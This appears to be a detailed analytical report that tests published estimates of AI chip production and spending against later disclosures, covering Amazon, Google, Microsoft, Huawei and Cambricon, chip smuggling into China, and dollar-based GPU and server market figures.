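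Which input was wrong depends on what Amazon meant. If the two sites held 1.03 million chips, they accounted for 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million, near the top of the range that Epoch's assumptions allow (42–77%). If all of Project Rainier held only 500,000, its share was 36%, below the bottom of that range. In that case, Epoch overestimated both the number of chips at the sites and their share of the total, and the second mistake partly offset the first.

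Morgan Stanley's forecast was much closer, although the bank made it in February 2025. It expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. A SemiAnalysis production chart suggests that about a fifth of all Trainium2 chips were made in 2024, which would leave 1.12 million of Amazon's 1.4 million for 2025.

The bank based its forecast on Amazon's allocation of CoWoS wafers. All Trainium2 chips go through CoWoS, so the bank didn't need to know which customer used them or where Amazon installed them. It mainly had to convert wafers to chips, while Epoch had to estimate the contents of two sites and then two shares, none of which it could observe directly.

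The near-exact match was still partly luck. TSMC could have changed the allocation during the year, and chips leave packaging some time before Amazon receives them. The split between years is also uncertain. If 30% of the chips dated from 2024, the 2025 figure would be 980,000 and the forecast would have been 12% too high. Morgan Stanley also expected 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, but Amazon hasn't published a comparable number.

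Amazon's disclosure is also slightly imprecise. The company reported 1.4 million chips "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, and said "over 1.4M" on its earnings call. The number also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch suggests an error of perhaps 10% for these reasons, which is small compared with the gap between 1.4 million and 2.5 million.

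Epoch could have suspected from an earlier statement that its estimate was too high. In December 2025, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said that the company had deployed "more than 1 million Trainium processors", according to Tom's Hardware. That was only a minimum, but if Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, he would probably have said more than two million.

A later statement supports the lower count. In April 2026, Amazon reported that it had received at least 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. Epoch's revised timeline has about 450,000 Trainium2 chips arriving in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second. If deliveries continued at the same pace in early 2026, about 1.2 million would have arrived over the 12 months, or 57% of Amazon's total. Scaling the timeline up to match Epoch's original count of 2.5 million would give 2.1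 million Trainium2 chips over the same 12 months, leaving almost no room for Nvidia chips in Amazon's total.

Amazon's most recent figure doesn't separate Trainium from other AI accelerators. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, quotes chief executive Andy Jassy as saying in October that the company installs an accelerator about every 14 seconds. That rate, about 2.25 million a year, sets an upper limit for Trainium but gives little indication of its share.

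No similar disclosure exists for Amazon's older chips. If Omdia was right that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, and about 300,000 were Trainium2, the other million were older models. The SemiAnalysis chart suggests only about 200,000. Epoch rates these older chips at around 30% of a Trainium2, so the fivefold disagreement comes to roughly 160,000 H100e. The disagreement matters much more when Omdia's figure is used to measure growth in Amazon's chip deliveries. Omdia's 1.3 million for 2024 is higher than the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that arrived in 2025, so comparing the two would suggest that deliveries fell while Amazon was expanding rapidly.

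### Google: from Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's managers have said that custom AI chips make up about 65–70% of that revenue and networking equipment makes up the rest, so custom chips brought in roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Epoch subtracts $987 million for Meta, the other main customer, and gets $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

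Omdia's *Demand for Google's TPU chips accelerates challenging NVIDIA's dominance* (2024) takes a similar approach but gives a wider range, $6 billion to $9 billion. Custom chips would then make up 50% to 75% of Broadcom's $12 billion AI revenue target. Omdia notes that its figure includes a substantial number of MTIA chips, so a forecaster who assigned all of it to Google would overcount TPUs.

Epoch estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion, or 90%, of Broadcom's $13 billion in custom-chip revenue in 2025. Scaling up the 2024 figure in line with Google's capital spending gives $12 billion to $13 billion, and other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. Google's share will be harder to estimate from 2026, because Broadcom now has six major custom-chip customers. HSBC expected Google's share to be 78% in 2026. If Meta stops disclosing its payments, Epoch will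 also lose one of the few amounts it can subtract from Broadcom's revenue.

To convert the spending into a chip count, Epoch estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's margin. The table compares Epoch's central price estimates with those of a semiconductor research firm that Epoch doesn't name.

| TPU | Estimated production cost | Epoch's central price | Research firm's price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
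| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The two agree closely on the three older chips but not on the v7, which matters most for recent growth. The Information also reported a price of $12,000 for the v7, and another analyst estimated $13,000. For every $10 billion that Google spends on the v7, a price of $8,000 gives 1.25 million chips and $13,000 gives 769,000. At about 2.3 H100e per chip, those counts equal 2.9 million and 1.8 million H100e, respectively.

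The higher prices are more consistent with what Broadcom has said about its profits. If a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, as Epoch estimates, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31–43%, but Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that margins on custom AI chips had fallen to 45–50%. The low price could still be right if Epoch's cost estimate is too high, or if the price covers only part of the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek also helped develop the v7. If Google pays MediaTek separately for some of the chips, an estimate based only on Broadcom's revenue will miss them.

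Omdia's count of 1.5 million TPUs for 2024 is plausible given Epoch's estimate of Google's spending. Dividing that estimate by 1.5 million gives $4,700 to $5,000 per chip, which is between the prices of the v5e and v5p, the two main models that year. But this is a weak check, because the same spending would buy about 1.2 million chips if all were v5p and as many as 2.8 million if all were v5e.

The assumed mix of TPU models matters even more for estimates of computing power. In late January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after feedback from experts. The revision assumed that production switched more quickly to new models, with the v6e dominant by early 2025, and that Broadcom's margins were slightly lower. Epoch reports that these changes added 36% to total computing power but only 5% to the number of chips and 3% to Google's total cost. The average TPU in the revised estimates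 was therefore 29% more powerful.

Newer TPUs offer much more computing power per dollar than older ones, whereas Nvidia's A100 and H100 cost about the same per unit of computing power. A v6e costs Google about 1.5 times as much as a v5e in Epoch's model, but the ratio of their speeds is much larger. A forecaster can therefore estimate the number of TPUs almost correctly and still be wrong by a third about their combined computing power.

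The revision is probably an improvement, since people who know the production schedule suggested the changes. But Epoch had no count from Google to check either version against, and acknowledges that the actual mix "could differ substantially" from its assumptions.

### Microsoft's 200,000 Maia chips

The Financial Times article also reported that Microsoft installed about 200,000 of its Maia chips in 2024. The NZ Herald's version describes Microsoft as "far ahead" in developing its own chip, but the same sentence gives "only" 200,000 units, compared with more than a million at each of the other three companies. Heise online describes Microsoft as lagging behind, which fits the numbers better.

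Later reports cast doubt on even this count. According to Tom's Hardware, the first version, the Maia 100, reportedly never ran production AI services at scale. In late 2025, The Next Platform described Microsoft as still working on its Maia chips. Microsoft could have installed 200,000 for testing and minor internal work, but at the roughly $4,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates Amazon pays for each Trainium2, they would have cost $800 million.

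No public unit count confirms or rules out Omdia's figure, and a forecaster could reasonably leave the Maia 100 out of an estimate of usable compute. It is harder to justify leaving out its successor, the Maia 200, which Microsoft began deploying in January 2026 and uses to run OpenAI's models. Its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times that of an H100, so 200,000 of them would add 500,000 H100e.

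## How reliable are estimates of China's chip supply?

Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, does not publish chip counts, and some of the most powerful chips in China are smuggled in, violating American export controls. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 812,000 chips, and estimates of smuggling vary even more. Cambricon, a smaller designer, does publish its unit sales, so analysts' estimates can be checked directly in this one case.

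### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. Epoch AI collected estimates of their volumes from the Financial Times, the Chinese news site 36kr, Bernstein, SemiAnalysis, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. IDC's count for 2025 became public around April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The last column below counts a 910B as 0.34 H100e and a 910C as 0.77, in line with Epoch's central estimates. Where a source doesn't split its total between the two chips, the range runs from all 910Bs to all 910Cs.

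| Year and source | 910B | 910C | Total | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024, Financial Times | 200,000 | – | – | 68,000 |
| 2024, 36kr | 400,000 | – | – | 136,000 |
| 2024, Bernstein | 450,000 | – | – | 153,000 |
| 2024, SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 192,000 |
| 2025, Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 68,000–154,000 |
| 2025, Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 231,000 |
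| 2025, Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 389,000 |
| 2025, SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 554,000 |
| 2025, IDC | – | – | 812,000 | 276,000–625,000 |

SemiAnalysis counted 15% more chips than Bernstein for 2025, but its figures imply 43% more computing power because it assumed that Huawei had largely switched to the 910C. Even if both firms had counted 800,000 chips, an even split between 910Bs and 910Cs would give 444,000 H100e, while SemiAnalysis's proportions would give 551,000. Epoch estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for 2025. It follows SemiAnalysis on the 910C because that firm explained its reasoning in much more detail.

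The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips is the outlier. Epoch suggests it may cover only chips made entirely by Chinese suppliers. Much of Huawei's output didn't meet that definition. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues argue that production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies. But a strict definition would give a number far below 200,000, since CXMT, China's main memory maker, had shipped very little HBM. The department may have counted chips with Chinese-made dies and foreign memory, or it may have underestimated production.

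Huawei's revenue also makes 200,000 look too low as a count of all the chips it sold. The Financial Times put its 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. That would be $37,500 per chip if Huawei sold 200,000, which is more than Nvidia charged for the faster H100, and about $9,200 if it sold IDC's 812,000. Some of the revenue may have come from complete systems, but even if half did, 200,000 chips would have cost almost $19,000 each. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates Huawei's AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone. If that means the year's total was above $7.5 billion, the low count is even less plausible.

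IDC's total for Huawei, 812,000, is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's, but it isn't clear that the two firms counted the same products. IDC also reports that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025. Nvidia's last quarter of H20 sales before the April 2025 ban brought in $4.6 billion, or only about 400,000 chips at Epoch's price, so IDC's Nvidia figure probably includes many cheaper cards. If IDC counted Huawei's products as broadly, its total overstates the number of 910-series chips.

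### Dies, memory and yield

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's other dies, can produce more of them than Huawei can turn into finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's 2025 output to be enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they forecast only 805,000 finished chips, including those made with TSMC dies, because Huawei was short of memory. An analyst who estimated shipments from SMIC's die production alone would have forecast almost twice as many.

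Most of the memory came from a stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the December 2024 announcement of American controls and their enforcement. Each 910C needs eight stacks and each 910B needs four. If 20% of chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes in its September 2026 report on Huawei, SemiAnalysis's 2025 count would require 7.3 million stacks. Epoch also assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. The high count is therefore feasible, although the same analysts produced the stockpile estimate.

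Estimates based on SMIC's factory capacity depend heavily on yield, which falls steeply as dies get larger:

Y = e^(−D × A)

where Y is the fraction of dies that work, D is the number of defects per unit of area, and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a 910C die of about 665 mm² would have a yield of 18%. With a third fewer defects, the yield would be 32%, and the same number of wafers would produce 78% more working dies. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so outsiders can't rule out either figure.

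### Cambricon's accounts as a test

The annual report of Shanghai-listed Cambricon, *2025年年度报告* (2026), shows revenue of 6.5 billion yuan, up 453% in a year. Epoch AI cites the same report for 2025 production of 127,673 chips and sales of 117,436. The table compares these unit figures with outside estimates.

| Source | Published | Estimate for 2025 | Compared with production | Compared with sales |
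|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goldman Sachs | after the first-half results | 145,000 | +14% | +23% |
| Goldman Sachs | by early December 2025 | 142,000 | +11% | +21% |
| Caixin Global | October 2025 | at most about 80,000 | −37% | −32% |
| IDC | about April 2026 | 116,000 | −9% | −1% |

Saleem's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China's NVIDIA Cambricon As It Glows* gives the first Goldman Sachs figure as expected shipments. Tom's Hardware describes the second as the number Cambricon would make, so 11% may be a fairer measure of its error. The low figure appeared in an AI-generated background note beside an article by Caixin Global (2025) and deserves little weight. IDC's near-perfect match is not evidence of forecasting skill, because Cambricon had already published its results. Epoch lists JPMorgan and SemiAnalysis among its sources on Cambricon but gives no 2025 unit estimate from either.

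An outdated price could explain Goldman's error. Epoch calculates that Cambricon's main data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, sold for an average of about 46,560 yuan in 2024. Dividing the 2025 revenue by that price gives 139,000 chips, close to Goldman's 142,000. But the average price in 2025 was 26% higher, perhaps because ByteDance, by far the largest customer in 2024, had negotiated a discount.

Cambricon's totals also include small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 of these and gets 110,232 Siyuan 590s, which would make Goldman's later estimate 29% too high. The subtraction is uncertain. Cambricon sold about 13,900 more chips in 2024 than it produced, and Epoch estimates the price of the small chips by assuming that they account for the whole difference. Some of it could instead be stock from earlier years.

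The error hardly affects estimates of China's total computing power, since 32,000 Siyuan 590s equal only about 8,000 H100 equivalents. But it shows how far off a bank's estimate of a listed company's volume can be, even when the year is almost over. Huawei publishes much less, so estimates of its volume are likely to have similar or larger errors.

### Forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign memory. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. A year later, Epoch estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

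| Chip | Memory | Epoch's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two forecasts give nearly the same number of chips that China's own HBM could support, partly because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's data on CXMT's capacity. They differ on the other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model that processes the user's input, where memory speed matters less. The stockpile also seems to have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. A forecaster who treated HBM as a hard limit would have predicted a steep decline in chip numbers when they were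 set to nearly double.

Computing power is growing more slowly than the number of chips because the 950 is rated at only about half an H100, below the 910C. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips is 88% higher than its estimate for 2025, but those chips equal 880,000 H100e, which is 66% more than the 530,000 it estimated for 2025.

Other 2026 figures cover different products. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. If every chip used two dies, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%, with Huawei shipping more than half. This implies that they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards. Much of the difference is probably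 because DIGITIMES includes only "high-end" chips.

Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report described by Invezz (2025). Bloomberg called this more than triple the previous year's output, but it would be 4.3 times the sales Cambricon later disclosed. TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's production lines could sharply limit the increase, and TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* gives a reported yield of just 20%. Neither company has yet published a full-year count to test the 2026 targets.

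### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Three groups have estimated how many restricted Nvidia chips reached China: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy; and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares their results. The figures below are in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
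|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by multiplying the number of vendors in the country's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. ChinaTalk used that estimate for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. It counted CNAS's 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), although CNAS assumed that about a third were slower A100s. Using Epoch's conversion of 103,000 H100e would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

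Epoch combined two estimates. The first follows CNAS's vendor method, with an added allowance for buyers who import chips without a reseller, and gives 700,000 H100e. The second starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Epoch lowers this figure to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000 H100e.

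Two cases make up 89% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but the indictment states only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them, and Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e before any discount.

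The assumed detection rate affects the estimate even more. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 H100e of smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a true total of 125,000, and a rate of 10% would imply a million. Nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch bases its median of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

New evidence can change the estimates quickly. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The three estimates overlap, but this only weakly confirms them because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on CNAS's work. Epoch's September 2026 analysis of customs data, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, supports the existence of large-scale smuggling. It found a pattern consistent with $3 billion of chips passing through Malaysia.

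### ChinaTalk's two totals

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies own or can rent:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
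| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei provides 78% of the computing power from Chinese-designed chips. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures from Epoch, so any error in Epoch's Ascend counts carries over into ChinaTalk's estimate. The largest and least certain item in that estimate is rented computing power, which ChinaTalk calculated from known data-centre projects and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. A forecaster adding up countries' chips should leave it out, because those chips already count towards the countries where they are installed. Without it, China's total is 1.8 million H100 equivalents, or about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch later used customs records and estimated a similar share, about 10% since 2022.

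A companion article, Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* in ChinaTalk, estimates supply from the work the chips do. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He assumed that the chips running these services are busy 55% of the time, which gives 431,000 H100e. Adding about 128,000 for training makes 558,000 after rounding. He then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's chips in use at any moment, and got 2.8 million H100e.

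The two authors didn't compare totals until they had finished, so neither adjusted a result to fit the other's. But the last step multiplies the demand estimate by five. With 10% instead of 20%, the total is 5.6 million, and with 30% it is 1.9 million. A low percentage is plausible, since ChinaTalk has also described how local governments and inexperienced companies put many chips in scattered data centres with little demand. But this range would match almost any reasonable supply estimate.

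The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work, and dividing it by 20%, the share of chips that are active, adds idle chips again. Corvino's training estimate of 298 million chip-hours a year equals about 34,000 H100e running continuously. Adding the 237,000 for services gives 271,000 active H100e, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total.

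An official Chinese figure provides a partial check. iiMedia Research's *关于“寒武纪-U”的报告* puts the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 1,590 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in 2025, up from 725 in 2024. A reader of ChinaTalk's supply article traced the 2025 number to a government speech. iiMedia doesn't state the number format. The 2025 figure equals 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. It is also unclear whether officials included smuggled chips.

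### The argument over export controls

Supporters of export controls use these estimates to argue that China can't replace the chips it can't buy. Patel and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They concluded that memory controls were working and that selling Nvidia's newer chips to China would help it through a shortage. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also argues for keeping the controls, in response to the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and attributes much of the gap to export controls.

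Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would gain from more sales to China, argues that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. He points to its large share of ordinary chip manufacturing and says that developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as saying in an interview, "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" The American government has also had a diplomatic reason to allow sales. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called renewed Nvidia sales necessary to restart Chinese exports of important materials.

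A low count of Huawei's chips makes export controls look more effective, and the department that administers the controls published the lowest count for 2025. But SemiAnalysis, which strongly supports the controls, published a count four times as high, so a source's policy position is a poor guide to its numbers. People on either side of the debate can use smuggling estimates, because some see smuggling as a reason to enforce the controls better and others see it as a reason to doubt that the controls can work. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers, partly because nobody can measure how much computing power those customers rent.

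The estimates are accurate enough to show that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Even if Epoch had undercounted Huawei's 2026 output by half, the true figure would be less than 8% of Nvidia's. The estimates are much less useful for testing Huang's claim that China has enough chips, because they don't measure how well the chips work in practice. Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100e for 2026 is substantial compared with the fewer than 4 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025. But Epoch reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

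## What can market-size figures in dollars tell a compute forecaster?

Forecasters who can't find a chip count sometimes start from a dollar figure for the "GPU market" or the "server market" instead. Such figures come in three kinds:

- reported revenue, which a company states in its accounts, such as the $115.3 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the fiscal year ending in January 2025;
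- a market-size estimate, which is a research firm's calculation of what all buyers spent in a past year;
- a forecast of what buyers will spend in future.

Press releases often put an estimate and a forecast in the same sentence, and the publication date may be the only way to tell them apart. A "2025 market size" published in May 2025 is mostly a forecast.

### How much did the world spend on data-centre GPUs?

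Estimates of the data center GPU market's size in dollars in 2024 differ by a factor of seven. The lowest are in Grand View Research's *Data Center GPU Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis*, 360iResearch's *Data Center GPU Market* and the reseller GII's listing for *全球資料中心 GPU 市場*. Global Market Insights' *Data Center GPU Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) gives a figure in the middle. The highest are in MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center GPU Market*, Versha V.'s *Data Center GPU Market* (Kings Research, 2025) and Stratview Research's *Data Center GPU Market Size, Share, Trend, Forecast, Competitive Analysis*.

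| Source | World market, 2024 | Compared with Nvidia's $102.3 billion from computing products |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grand View Research | $14.5 billion | 14% |
| 360iResearch | $25.1 billion | 25% |
| GII | $36.0 billion | 35% |
| Global Market Insights | $60.0 billion | 59% |
| MarketsandMarkets | $87.3 billion | 85% |
| Versha V. | $101.6 billion | 99% |
| Stratview Research | $106.8 billion | 104% |

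Nvidia's accounts set a minimum for these totals. Its $102.3 billion includes some software, cloud services and other server parts, and deducting the most that Epoch AI allows for them leaves about $86 billion. Roughly $5 billion more has to come off because the fiscal year ended almost a month after the calendar year and sales were rising quickly. Nvidia alone must therefore have sold at least about $80 billion of data-centre GPUs in 2024, so the four lowest estimates of the world market can't be right.

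These estimates are wrong even allowing for differences in scope. Global Market Insights puts the 2025 market at $124.7 billion and Nvidia's share at 83%, or $103.5 billion. Nvidia earned more than that, $111.0 billion, from computing products between February and October 2025 alone. Global Market Insights counts only GPUs and the hardware on the same board, which is narrower than Nvidia's computing revenue, but not by enough to explain the gap. Its growth rate is also wrong, because it has the market more than doubling in 2025, while Nvidia's computing revenue rose by about 57%, assuming that computing products made up 80% of data-centre revenue in the final quarter. The firm's page also cites Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the previous fiscal year, which is almost twice the firm's own estimate of the 2024 market.

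Grand View Research's figures are even harder to explain. An earlier edition, *Data Center GPU Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report*, put the market at $14.9 billion in 2023, slightly more than the later edition gives for 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled between those years. The earlier figure is close to the $15.0 billion that Nvidia earned in its fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, so an analyst may have confused the fiscal year with the calendar year. The accounting inquiry reported by Hürriyet Daily News doesn't explain Grand View's low total, since Nvidia's actual computing revenue would match that total only if the company had overstated it sevenfold.

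Grand View Research's GPU figures also contradict its own server report, *GPU Server Market to Reach USD 1,545.2 billion by 2033* (2026), which values GPU servers at $174.3 billion in 2025. Working back from the growth rate in its GPU report gives only about $16 billion of data-centre GPUs that year, or 9% of the servers' value. GPUs normally make up most of a GPU server's cost. If a complete server costs 38% more than its GPUs, as in the H100 cost breakdown that Epoch cites, $174.3 billion of servers would contain about $126 billion of GPUs.

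Two reports on the whole GPU market give totals for 2024 that are below the minimum for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs alone, even though they also count chips for gaming and personal computers. Fortune Business Insights' *Graphic Processing Unit (GPU) Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* (2025) gives $65.8 billion, including GPU rental, and Arizton's *Global Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market Research Report 2025* gives $70.0 billion. Fortune Business Insights expected all GPUs and rentals to bring in $84.3 billion in 2025, but its promotional text *Data Center GPU Market is Thriving to Boom* puts data-centre GPUs alone at $125.0 billion that year, which is 48% more.

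The three highest estimates for 2024 are plausible as totals for GPUs, though not all of them fit their stated scope. Versha V. defines the market as the hardware and infrastructure that support GPUs in data centres. That should include most of Nvidia's networking products, so the total should exceed Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue even before adding other suppliers. MarketsandMarkets defines its market as the processors themselves, and its $87.3 billion is enough to cover Nvidia's GPU sales plus a small amount from AMD and others.

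MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Accelerator Market Size and Share Analysis* gives a different figure, $124.0 billion, perhaps partly because it should also cover chips other than GPUs. But the $37 billion gap between the two figures is more than four times Broadcom's estimated revenue from custom AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year, so custom chips probably don't account for all of it.

Careless text in a report doesn't reliably indicate that its figures are wrong. The methodology for the MarketsandMarkets GPU report refers to interviews about the "image sensor market", and the report's list of major companies describes Nvidia and AMD as leaders in "aerospace testing". The publisher evidently reuses text between reports, but this report's 2024 total is still one of the few consistent with Nvidia's accounts.

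Some large "GPU" figures measure rental revenue rather than chip purchases. In *GPU as a service (GPUaaS)*, Attwood (2026) forecasts that customers will spend about $844 billion on rented GPUs in 2032 if OpenAI and Anthropic roughly meet their announced commitments. A cloud company can rent out one chip for several years, so rental revenue includes payments for chips bought years earlier. Adding rental revenue to hardware sales would count the same chips twice.

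### Server forecasts and what followed

In late 2023, Galabov and colleagues at Omdia forecast that the server market would be worth $195.6 billion in 2027. Omdia had counted $25.5 billion of server revenue in the third quarter of 2023, equivalent to $102 billion a year, so the forecast implied growth of about 18% a year. A year later, Omdia estimated that companies would spend $229 billion on servers in 2024, according to the NZ Herald, so the market seemed to have passed the 2027 forecast three years early.

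The two figures may be defined differently, since one measures server revenue and the other technology companies' spending. The 2024 estimate agrees well with IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025), which puts vendors' revenue for the year at $235.7 billion. But IDC's total for the last quarter of 2023, $40.5 billion, is 59% higher than Omdia's for the quarter before. Sales probably didn't rise that much in three months, so Omdia's 2023 figures may cover fewer products or value them differently.

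Omdia's forecast was too low even with a generous correction for possible differences in definitions. Raising it by the full 59% gives about $310 billion for 2027. IDC later counted $166.3 billion of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and two quarters at that level would total $333 billion, more than the adjusted forecast for all of 2027. The uncertainty about definitions affects only how early the market overtook the forecast.

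Omdia's Vlad Galabov also said in late 2024 that 43% of server spending had gone to Nvidia and that "we're close to the peak". He meant Nvidia's share, and he seems to have been roughly right about it. Nvidia's computing revenue for the fiscal year was 43% of IDC's server total for 2024. Its total revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026 was $96.2 billion. If 93% of that came from data centres, as in the following quarter, and computing products made up 80% of data-centre revenue, they brought in about $72 billion, again 43% of IDC's total for roughly the same quarter.

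Nvidia's sales kept growing because the whole market did. IDC's quarterly total more than doubled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. A forecaster who read "close to the peak" as a prediction about Nvidia's revenue would have missed most of its growth.

Forecasts made halfway through a year can still be too low. In June 2025, IDC (2025) expected the server market to grow by about 45% that year, to $366 billion. IDC later put 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at $318 billion. If all of that went to servers, the June forecast would leave only $48 billion for other servers, whereas servers without GPUs brought in somewhat less than half of $235.7 billion in 2024. If non-AI servers brought in $80 billion to $100 billion in 2025, the total was around $400 billion and the June forecast was about 10% too low.

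The same forecast shows that estimates of past years can change too. Growth of 45% to $366 billion implies that the market was worth about $252 billion in 2024, 7% more than IDC had announced in March. A forecaster who compared the June forecast with the March total would have calculated growth of 55%.

### Chip forecasts and what followed

In early 2025, TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators* projected a market of $457 billion by 2030, including $342 billion for GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If computing products again made up 80% of that, Nvidia was selling them at a rate of about $344 billion a year, roughly what TechInsights had projected for all companies' GPU sales in 2030.

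Other long-range forecasts were lower still. MarketsandMarkets expected $228 billion for data-centre GPUs in 2030. For 2032, Versha V. expected $267 billion and Stratview Research $295 billion. Technavio forecast that the market would grow by $54 billion between 2024 and 2029, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew in fiscal 2025 alone.

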